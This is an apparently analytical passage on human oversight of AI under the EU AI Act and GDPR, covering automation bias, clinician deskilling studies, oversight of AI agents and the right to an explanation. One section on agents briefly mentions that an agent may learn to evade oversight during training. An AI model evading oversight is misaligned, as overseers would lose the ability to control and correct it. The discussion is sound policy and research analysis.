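*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties for failed oversight, points out that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. Article 14 is therefore more demanding than a rule that only requires a signature, though it is less demanding in one respect, because it doesn't require a human to make the decision.

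Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference by comparing a gate with a switch. If the agency cannot pay a claim until a caseworker approves it, the caseworker is a gate. If the system pays claims by itself and the caseworker has an hour to block each payment, the caseworker is a switch. Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 is a switch, so an overseer need not take part in every decision, but the natural reading of Article 22 of the GDPR requires a gate.

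They also argue that a well-prepared overseer who can intervene can protect people better than a required human approval that is always given. This is convincing as far as individual claimants are concerned. An overseer who studies the system and intervenes in the right 50 cases does more good than 30 caseworkers who click "approve" all day.

The comparison is less favourable for collective influence. A handful of overseers might satisfy Article 14, which does not require the agency to keep the 31 caseworkers needed to review every claim. Those caseworkers can obstruct an unlawful policy only if they are still willing and able to refuse, so keeping them just to sign decisions would achieve little.

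The same person may have to do both jobs. A caseworker, for example, may approve claims and also be expected to notice when the system has gone wrong. Baum and Laux warn that combining these roles can make the overseer lose critical distance. One remedy they suggest is for an independent person to review patterns across many decisions. The reviewer could notice that caseworkers used to reject one recommendation in ten and now reject one in a thousand, which nobody could tell from a single file. Article 14 permits such a review but does not expressly require it.

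The law also doesn't set a rate at which overseers should override the system. This is sensible, since a quota would push caseworkers to reject sound recommendations. But without one, regulators need another way to tell whether oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct faulty outputs.

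Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments give evidence of whether overseers catch errors, but they need specialists, their results may not carry over from one office to another, and they might have to be repeated after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the technical standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026.

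### What became of human-in-command

The EU's advisers had earlier taken a broader view of oversight. In 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human agency and oversight. Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the guidelines' three approaches to oversight. One is a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision cycle, though this is often impossible or undesirable. Another is a human on the loop, who can take part in the design cycle and monitor the system in use.

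The third approach, human-in-command, covers the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, societal, legal and ethical effects, as well as decisions about when and how to use it. A person in command of the benefits system might accept that its recommendations are good and still insist that caseworkers decide a fifth of claims unaided to keep their skill. That person might also conclude that the agency should not use the system for disability claims.

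Part of this idea survived in Article 14. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief by the think tank cep, lists the ability to override AI decisions and to decide not to use AI in specific situations among the guidelines' examples of oversight. Both powers are now in the article's fourth paragraph. The attention to wider economic and societal effects is missing, and was already missing from the Commission's first draft of April 2021, before Parliament and the member states began to negotiate.

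Article 14 of the Act requires that an overseer be able to set the system aside in a particular case, but it does not require anyone to consider whether an agency should use the system at all. Article 27 separately requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems, but it does not give overseers a say in whether to use them.

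The loss was perhaps smaller than it appears, because the 2019 guidelines were voluntary and the person in command would probably have been a manager at the agency, with no particular duty to the public. Still, the guidelines described oversight as judging a system's place in society, while the binding law describes it as controlling the system's output.

Members of Parliament tried to restore some of the broader approach. In an opinion on the draft Act, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (2022) proposed a recital based on the expert group's seven requirements. It also wanted the preamble to recognise harm to "a person, a group of persons or society as a whole", which closely matches Smuha's categories of individual, collective and societal harm. In its June 2023 position, Parliament went further and proposed an article of general principles for all AI systems, including human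 agency and oversight. The final Act has no such article. Recital 27 lists the seven principles but describes them as non-binding, and recital 5 mentions societal harm without attaching any duty to it.

The European Parliament also wanted the Act to deal with harm to democracy and the rule of law. It adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its amendments would have let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list because they threatened democracy or the rule of law, and would have required providers to include such threats in their risk assessments. They would also have treated such harm as not easily reversible, which is close to Kulveit and co-authors' concern that lost influence is hard to regain.

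However, Parliament's version of Article 14 added only the environment to health, safety and fundamental rights as aims of human oversight, not democracy or the rule of law. The proposal to cover them in risk assessments could still have affected overseers indirectly, because oversight measures must match a system's risks. But the final text left them out of the provision on risk assessment and the test for new high-risk uses.

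Article 1 says the Act should protect fundamental rights "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". A lawyer could argue that "fundamental rights" must have the same broad meaning in Article 14. The argument has some force, but it would do little to help a caseworker decide which recommendation to reject.

### Who can prevent automation bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name any cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. The Commission's draft already contained the clause, and the fullest discussion they found is in an opinion of the Parliament, which warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement and "miss opportunities to gain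 experience and refine their skills". That warning about lost skills comes closer to structural disempowerment than anything in the final clause, which is only about overseers remaining aware of the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act gives the duty to the wrong organisation, or at least to only one of the right ones. Psychologists have linked automation bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment, screen layout and whether people must answer for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the working conditions. Yet Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the provider alone, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

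At the benefits agency, the software company might add a warning that the system can be wrong and a box where caseworkers record their reasons. If the agency then gives each caseworker 120 files a day, which leaves four minutes per file in an eight-hour day, the warning is unlikely to help much. The company cannot reduce the workload, and the agency can say that the Act never required it to deal with automation bias.

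Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by using Article 14 to interpret the "competence", "training" and "support" that Article 26 requires. On their reading, deployers must also counter the bias as far as they control its causes. They also argue that a notice alone should not satisfy the provider's duty, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Their reading is sensible, but until a court or a technical standard adopts it, an agency can follow the narrower one.

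Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. One wrong approval does not show that a caseworker relied too much on the system, since people also make mistakes on their own. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could examine the training material or check time stamps for decisions that took only a few seconds.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the overseer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that its provider considers fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But an overseer may still judge the result fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. It would be hard to prove that an overseer who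 accepted the result had deferred to the machine.

The Act also does not mention the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error as long as decision-making power does not shift to AI. If so, the clause on automation bias protects something close to collective control. But the Act never states such a purpose, and the tolerated errors harm people, such as a claimant whose valid claim is refused by an overcautious caseworker.

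Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision can be solely automated under the GDPR even when the organisation has followed Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and the overseer knew about automation bias. The benefits agency could therefore comply with the AI Act and breach the GDPR with the same procedure. This overlap is useful because Article 22 of the GDPR concerns what people actually contributed, while Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns what the design enables them to do.

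### Whether anyone can oversee an AI agent

The overseer in Article 14 watches a system whose output somebody can accept or reject. AI agents pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, using other software and often other agents. An agent at the benefits agency might request documents, query the tax office, calculate the award, pay it and write to the claimant. Legal scholars and philosophers spent much of 2026 debating whether Article 14 can work for such agents.

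Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 fits AI agents badly because it rests on the naive assumption that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents can act faster than people can follow, and people have only a limited understanding of how agents reach their decisions. An automatic emergency switch works only if somebody has foreseen the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent a letter or paid out money. Close supervision also removes much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

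According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an action in advance, except in biometric identification. The risk assessment determines whether overseers must approve actions beforehand, watch them as they happen or review them later. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, a person must be able to intervene in time. To keep this practical, the software could pause only the steps that depend on the disputed action. The benefits agent could then keep collecting documents while a caseworker considers whether to stop a payment.

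The paper is stricter than most critics about agents that evade oversight. An agent may learn to do this during training, so telling it not to isn't enough, and providers need controls outside the model. The paper also concludes that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. When published in April 2026, it described this as the law already in force, although the high-risk requirements still do not apply. It also cites the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no human in that position could have prevented.

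In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case that Article 14 can work. They accept that nobody can usefully check every step an agent takes, and move much of the oversight to before and after it acts. Beforehand, a person sets the rules, values and limits the agent must work within, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises these terms.

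Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of messages an hour. Each refusal of a meeting may be reasonable, but together the refusals leave a student without supervision. If the leader had to approve every reply, that would defeat the purpose of the agent. A better approach is for the leader to tell the agent in advance that students' requests matter, then read its record to see whether it followed that priority.

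Baum and colleagues match this procedure to the abilities in Article 14. Inspecting the agent's record helps the overseer understand and monitor the agent, and clearly stated rules help the overseer interpret its output. Being able to revise the rules, together with automatic safeguards that hand control back to the overseer, supports overriding and stopping the agent. This is a plausible reading of Article 14, which allows oversight measures to vary with a system's autonomy. The reading is weakest on overriding and stopping, because revising a rule after the agent has halted a claimant's payment does not help that claimant. The procedure therefore depends heavily on whether the agent detects when it needs human help.

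The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also acknowledge that present agents do not seem to meet their conditions for oversight, and conclude that organisations should defer high-risk uses that need such oversight until agents do. Their account of responsibility covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it can cover an institution. Their strongest argument therefore does not yet apply to a benefits agency.

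If it did, the change would affect collective control in two ways. The public can debate rules written in advance more easily than thousands of separate decisions, so parliament could demand to see the rules and vote on the important ones, although Article 14 gives neither parliament nor the public a part in writing them. The agency would also need even fewer people than it does with overseers who watch individual claims, since one set of rules can govern any number of agents.

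## Whether overseers keep the ability to decide otherwise

Experiments and field data are needed to show whether overseers use their power to reject a system's output when it is wrong. Most studies measure only whether overseers improve single decisions, for example by catching a claim that the system would wrongly refuse. They do not measure whether an institution's staff could still do the work without the system, which they must be able to do if a parliament is to keep the option of ordering them to switch it off. Staff can lose that ability even while single decisions improve.

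### Green's review of 41 policies

The best-known case against relying on overseers is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some stressed officials' freedom to override an algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. All of them assumed that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green found that the evidence suggested they can't.

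Green also argues that such policies can do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, reassure the public that an official checks every result, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Humanwashing*. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without describing what the human does.

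Green wrote before most offices had access to language models. In larger and better experiments since then, researchers have confirmed that overseers often miss a system's errors. They have also found that people do not always defer to a machine, and that people and AI do very well together in some kinds of work.

### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested oversight on two of the uses listed in Annex III, hiring and lending, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate job performance, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they played a game in which they could return or keep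 borrowed money.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data, and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

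The professionals had much of what Article 14 requires. They could see how each characteristic affected the grade, and they were free to ignore it. The researchers also warned the generic group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. They followed neither closely, picking the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the grades differed by two points. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the advice still changed their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those given fair advice favoured neither sex, and those given generic advice favoured men. The generic advice also shifted choices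 against Italians.

The professionals thought for themselves and departed from the advice almost half the time, but their departures did not remove the system's bias. A regulator who measured oversight by counting overrides could therefore miss that bias. A useful test has to compare how often overseers reject bad advice with how often they reject good advice.

The experiment's task, adding up numbers, poorly represents most jobs, nobody's career was at stake, and 12 choices are too few to show the effects of years of use. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note in their study of hiring that similar comparisons are rare. Even so, EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission, concluded from the result that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

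Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals are more directly relevant to collective control. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Overseers like these might correct a machine but would be unlikely to obstruct an unlawful policy.

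### When the system is wrong

Medicine offers clearer tests because a later diagnosis can show who was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to about 46% among very experienced ones.

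A missing warning can also mislead overseers, and it is harder to question than a recommendation. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Deployers will probably rely on training to make their overseers competent, but a trial with 44 physicians suggests that training may not be enough. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, yet those who received language model suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

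The researchers filled these tests with far more errors than a working system would make, so people would lose less accuracy in practice than the figures suggest. But someone who sees one error a month may find it harder to stay alert than someone who sees one every few minutes.

An overseer who looks at one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it caught a third of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors who received the alerts could not have worked this out from their own patients. This supports Baum and Laux's suggestion that an independent reviewer should examine patterns across many decisions.

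### When people do better with AI

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of missed cancers that surfaced later was no higher with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it.

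The results were very different for open-ended diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians used the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger, so the gap between how well a model performs alone and how much it helps a physician may have grown.

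Sánchez offers an explanation that fits both results, though nobody has tested it directly. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can easily check it by looking at the spot. A diagnosis is harder to check, because the physician has to redo much of the reasoning. In a benefits office, a flag for a missing payslip might likewise be easier to check than a judgement about whether a claimant's account of a disability is credible.

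If this is right, oversight works best on easy questions. Yet a study by the Berlin research institute HIIG on lending found human judgement most necessary in ambiguous cases. A law meant to have people handle the hard cases therefore needs to give them time to reach their own view. Ordering them to check the machine's answer is a weak substitute.

A broader survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, covered over a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where the AI was no better than people, but fell short where the AI was better. This is a strict measure, because a doctor with AI can outperform a doctor without it and still count as a loss if the AI alone would have done better still. But the finding suggests that oversight will be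 harder to justify as a way to improve individual decisions as AI systems improve. Anyone who wants to keep people involved will then need a different reason, such as the public's interest in being able to change course.

### Whether the overseer's skill survives

A new overseer may have gained the competence that Article 26 requires by doing the work unaided for years, but may then stop working that way.

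Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened to such a skill at four Polish clinics. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI during the period of about three months before its introduction with those done without it during the period of about three months after.

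The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size is uncertain. The researchers suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without the software.

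The study was observational, so its result may have other explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have found fewer growths because they were tired or hurried, or because the new patients had fewer. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for everything that changed between the periods.

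The study's results for doctors using the AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, these doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although this difference was not statistically significant. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so something else may have lowered it for all the patients. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that some of those trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. Their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

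A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared the same 13 doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, and their rate afterwards was 36.3%. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

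Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to an overseer who works beside a system every day and has to notice its mistakes, and the Norwegian study to a hospital that wants to switch its system off. A temporary loss would be good news for collective control, but the Norwegian doctors aimed to do only about 100 or more examinations with AI, which is a short time in a career.

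People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, a task close to what an overseer has to do.

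There is also contrary evidence. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible, because trainees learn what to look for when software points out a growth, while engineers get less practice when an assistant writes the code.

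Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to test whether its overseers can still do the work unaided. A lawyer could argue that an overseer who has lost the necessary competence no longer meets the article's requirement, but nobody would know about the loss without a test.

### Running the institution without the system

Even the colonoscopy studies measure only individual skill. To run without its AI system, an institution also needs enough staff who know how their tasks fit together, and forms, records and management that still work when the software is off.

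The closest evidence comes from accountants using software that was not AI. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which the information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. Once they no longer had the system, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers only one group, but these accountants had used their system for far longer than the doctors in either colonoscopy study, and they lost it entirely.

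The Swedish screening trial was a success for patients, but staff cuts based on its results could make it hard to return to ordinary reading. Suppose a screening programme with 100 full-time readers cut its staff in line with the 44% fall in workload. It would have 56 readers left and would need 44 more to return to ordinary reading, an increase of almost 80%. Radiologists take years to train, so the programme could not do this quickly even if every remaining reader had kept their skill. The trial measured workload, not jobs, and hospitals might use the time for other patients instead. But an evaluation that counts only cancers found would give the same good result in both cases.

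### Designing better oversight

Regulators have begun to take this research into account. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses common mistakes about overseers. One is the belief that a decision isn't automated if a person formally makes it. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to oversee it accordingly.

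The EDPS also wants systems to give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale for each output. A system should recognise cases it cannot handle, such as a benefit claim with conflicting income records, and pass them to a person with enough time to deal with them. The screen should prompt operators to think critically. These measures are sensible, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment is a reason not to expect too much from a rationale. The professionals in it had one and still followed biased advice as readily as fair advice.

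Better screens also do little for operators who lack authority. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. It cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to adjust grades in 2020 as a case of powerless oversight. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

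Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a more complete framework. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone.

Their framework also divides oversight among several people. One person watches individual outputs, another looks for problems across many cases and can have the system redesigned, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. Under this framework, someone would have been responsible for finding out how many cases the sepsis model missed. Gaube and colleagues add that organisations must provide time, resources and clear responsibilities.

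Taking over from a failed system comes closest to running the institution without it. But the goal is still to reduce the harm a system does, and the framework's definition of effectiveness does not count whether an institution loses the ability to stop using a system that works well. It would help to audit how competent clinicians are without assistance and to track how often they disagree with the AI, as Sánchez proposes. Such audits could reveal that clinicians' skills were declining before anyone needed them.

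Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent skill loss. The Polish doctors had scheduled days without AI, and they found fewer growths on those days. Practice might work better if clinics also gave doctors feedback on their unaided results, and this idea would be easy to test.

### Justifying a system before adopting it

Green doubts that better training and design can make human oversight work, and proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can perform it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

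Walter (2023) made a similar but narrower proposal in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Walter recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

Green's proposal addresses structural disempowerment better than Article 14 does, because it lets people refuse a system before an agency depends on it, while the experienced caseworkers are still there and the old procedure still works. The proposal would also bring back some of the human-in-command approach, this time with a role for the public.

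Green concedes that meaningful public participation is an open challenge. Few people will read a technical justification for benefits software, and those who do may be mostly contractors and campaigners. An elected committee or a randomly chosen panel of citizens could read it for everyone else, but its members would depend on experts to explain the evidence, and many of those experts may work for the companies that sell such software.

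Delay can also do harm. If caseworkers currently refuse many valid claims, a year of tests and hearings means another year of wrongful refusals. The agency should therefore compare the proposed system with its current practice, not with perfection. It would also have to decide how to handle software updates, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next, and a full public review of each version would be unworkable.

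The proposal also covers only government. Banks and employers have no electorate to approve their software, although their decisions can matter as much to people as an agency's. Even in government, voters may well accept one accurate, money-saving system after another without anybody asking them whether they want a state that can no longer work without AI. To put that question to them, an agency would have to include in its justification how many people could still do the work by hand and how long it would take to return to manual work.

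## What an explanation discloses, and to whom

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm to the public before they adopt it, whereas under EU law an organisation usually explains its system after it has made a decision, and only to the person concerned. If a benefits agency refuses a claim, the claimant may be able to demand an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act or Article 15 of the GDPR. Neither article helps a journalist or a member of parliament who wants to know how the agency treats claimants in general. Voters need that general knowledge to control the agency, so it matters whether anyone can assemble it from explanations of individual cases.

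### The elements of Article 86

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act contained no right to an explanation. Parliament added one. Among other conditions, the final wording, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the person asking to be the subject of a decision and to ask the deployer that made it. A benefits claimant would therefore ask the benefits agency for an explanation, not the company that built the software.

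It is less clear who must explain a decision when one company runs the system and another makes the decision. In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a phone company that buys a customer's credit score and then decides whether to offer a contract. They think the customer can probably demand an explanation from the credit agency, because it runs the system and its score is used to prepare the final decision.

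Article 86 applies only if the deployer decided "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 of the Act has the narrower phrase "based mainly upon", and some commentators conclude that the right does not cover decisions that a system only helped to prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot override an article, and that any significant influence on the result is enough, even if a person makes the decision. On this reading, the benefits agency would still owe an explanation if its caseworkers reviewed every claim properly, which is the main advantage of Article 86 over Article 22 of the GDPR. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) mentions fraud detection, where software picks out suspects and officials then investigate them. The GDPR right often does not apply there, and it never applies where a system uses no personal data.

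Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a provider has exempted its system as a minor aid, the right to an explanation does not apply, and the claimant may never learn why. Article 86 also excludes the Annex III entry on critical infrastructure, which covers systems such as AI safety components in the electricity supply. Individuals probably lose little, since such systems rarely decide anything about one person. But a town has a strong interest in knowing how a system chooses which districts lose power in a shortage, and its residents could not use Article 86 to find out.

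The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" give weight to the person's own view. Parliament's version also covered harm to "socio-economic well-being", but the final text does not. Commentators disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough. Hospes and colleagues think a serious financial loss can be enough.

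If the claimant meets all these conditions, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to Hospes and colleagues, explaining the role means stating when in the procedure the agency used the system and why, how much freedom the staff had to depart from it, and how they used that freedom in this case. The meaning of "main elements" is less clear. Parliament wanted deployers to disclose the main parameters and the related input data, but the final text mentions neither. Hospes and colleagues argue that deployers must still disclose the data and the weight of the important factors, since under recital 171 the explanation should enable people to exercise their rights. They cite one legal scholar who doubts that the weights are generally included.

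Hospes and colleagues also include the system's impact on individuals and society in their list of main elements. If courts accepted this, a claimant could ask what the system was doing to the welfare state. However, their arguments concern only the effects on the person asking, so a court would have little reason to require an explanation of the effects on society.

Two other paragraphs narrow the right. One allows exceptions under EU or national law, so a parliament could, within the limits of EU law, exempt a system that looks for tax fraud. Under the other, Article 86 applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not already provide such a right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), reads this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But "to the extent" could also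 mean that Article 86 still covers anything the GDPR leaves out, such as an account of what the staff did.

Article 86 sets no deadline, form or price for explanations. Hospes and colleagues recommend borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which an organisation normally answers within a month and free of charge. People also have to request an explanation. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but not to explain each result. BEUC wants the Commission's guidelines to encourage explanations without a request.

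### When anyone can use Article 86

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because Article 113 of the AI Act does not list it among the delayed provisions. But Article 113 does delay Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, until December 2027. Until then, no Annex III system counts as high-risk under the Act, so deployers have none to explain.

Article 86 is better read as being in force but having nothing to apply to in practice until December 2027. A claimant's lawyer could object that anybody can already see that Annex III lists benefits systems. The lawyer could add that the reasons for the delay have little to do with explanations. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators blamed late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist, and an agency needs neither to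 tell someone why it refused a claim. But being listed in Annex III does not settle whether a system is high-risk, because the exemption for minor aids, which is also part of Article 6, can take it out of that category.

*Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that systems already in use before the new date will generally come under the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly. If courts count the duty to explain among those obligations, an agency that installs its system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design might not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 for years.

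### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can already ask an organisation whether it makes solely automated decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the person's own result, until the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the question in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

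The phone company had refused the contract to a woman, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. CK tried to enforce the ruling, but the city of Vienna decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new.

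An expert appointed by the next court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the explanation was true.

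The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. Providing only a formula or describing every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An organisation cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the score it gave CK and the one behind the refusal.

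Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the material contains other people's personal data.

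This is a sensible solution for CK, since a judge can compare the company's account with what its system did, but it helps other people less. The expert's list of scores was the only item in the case that would have shown how the system treated them. Under the ruling, a judge may examine such a list and still withhold it from CK, who then cannot share it with anyone else.

### How national courts have used the ruling

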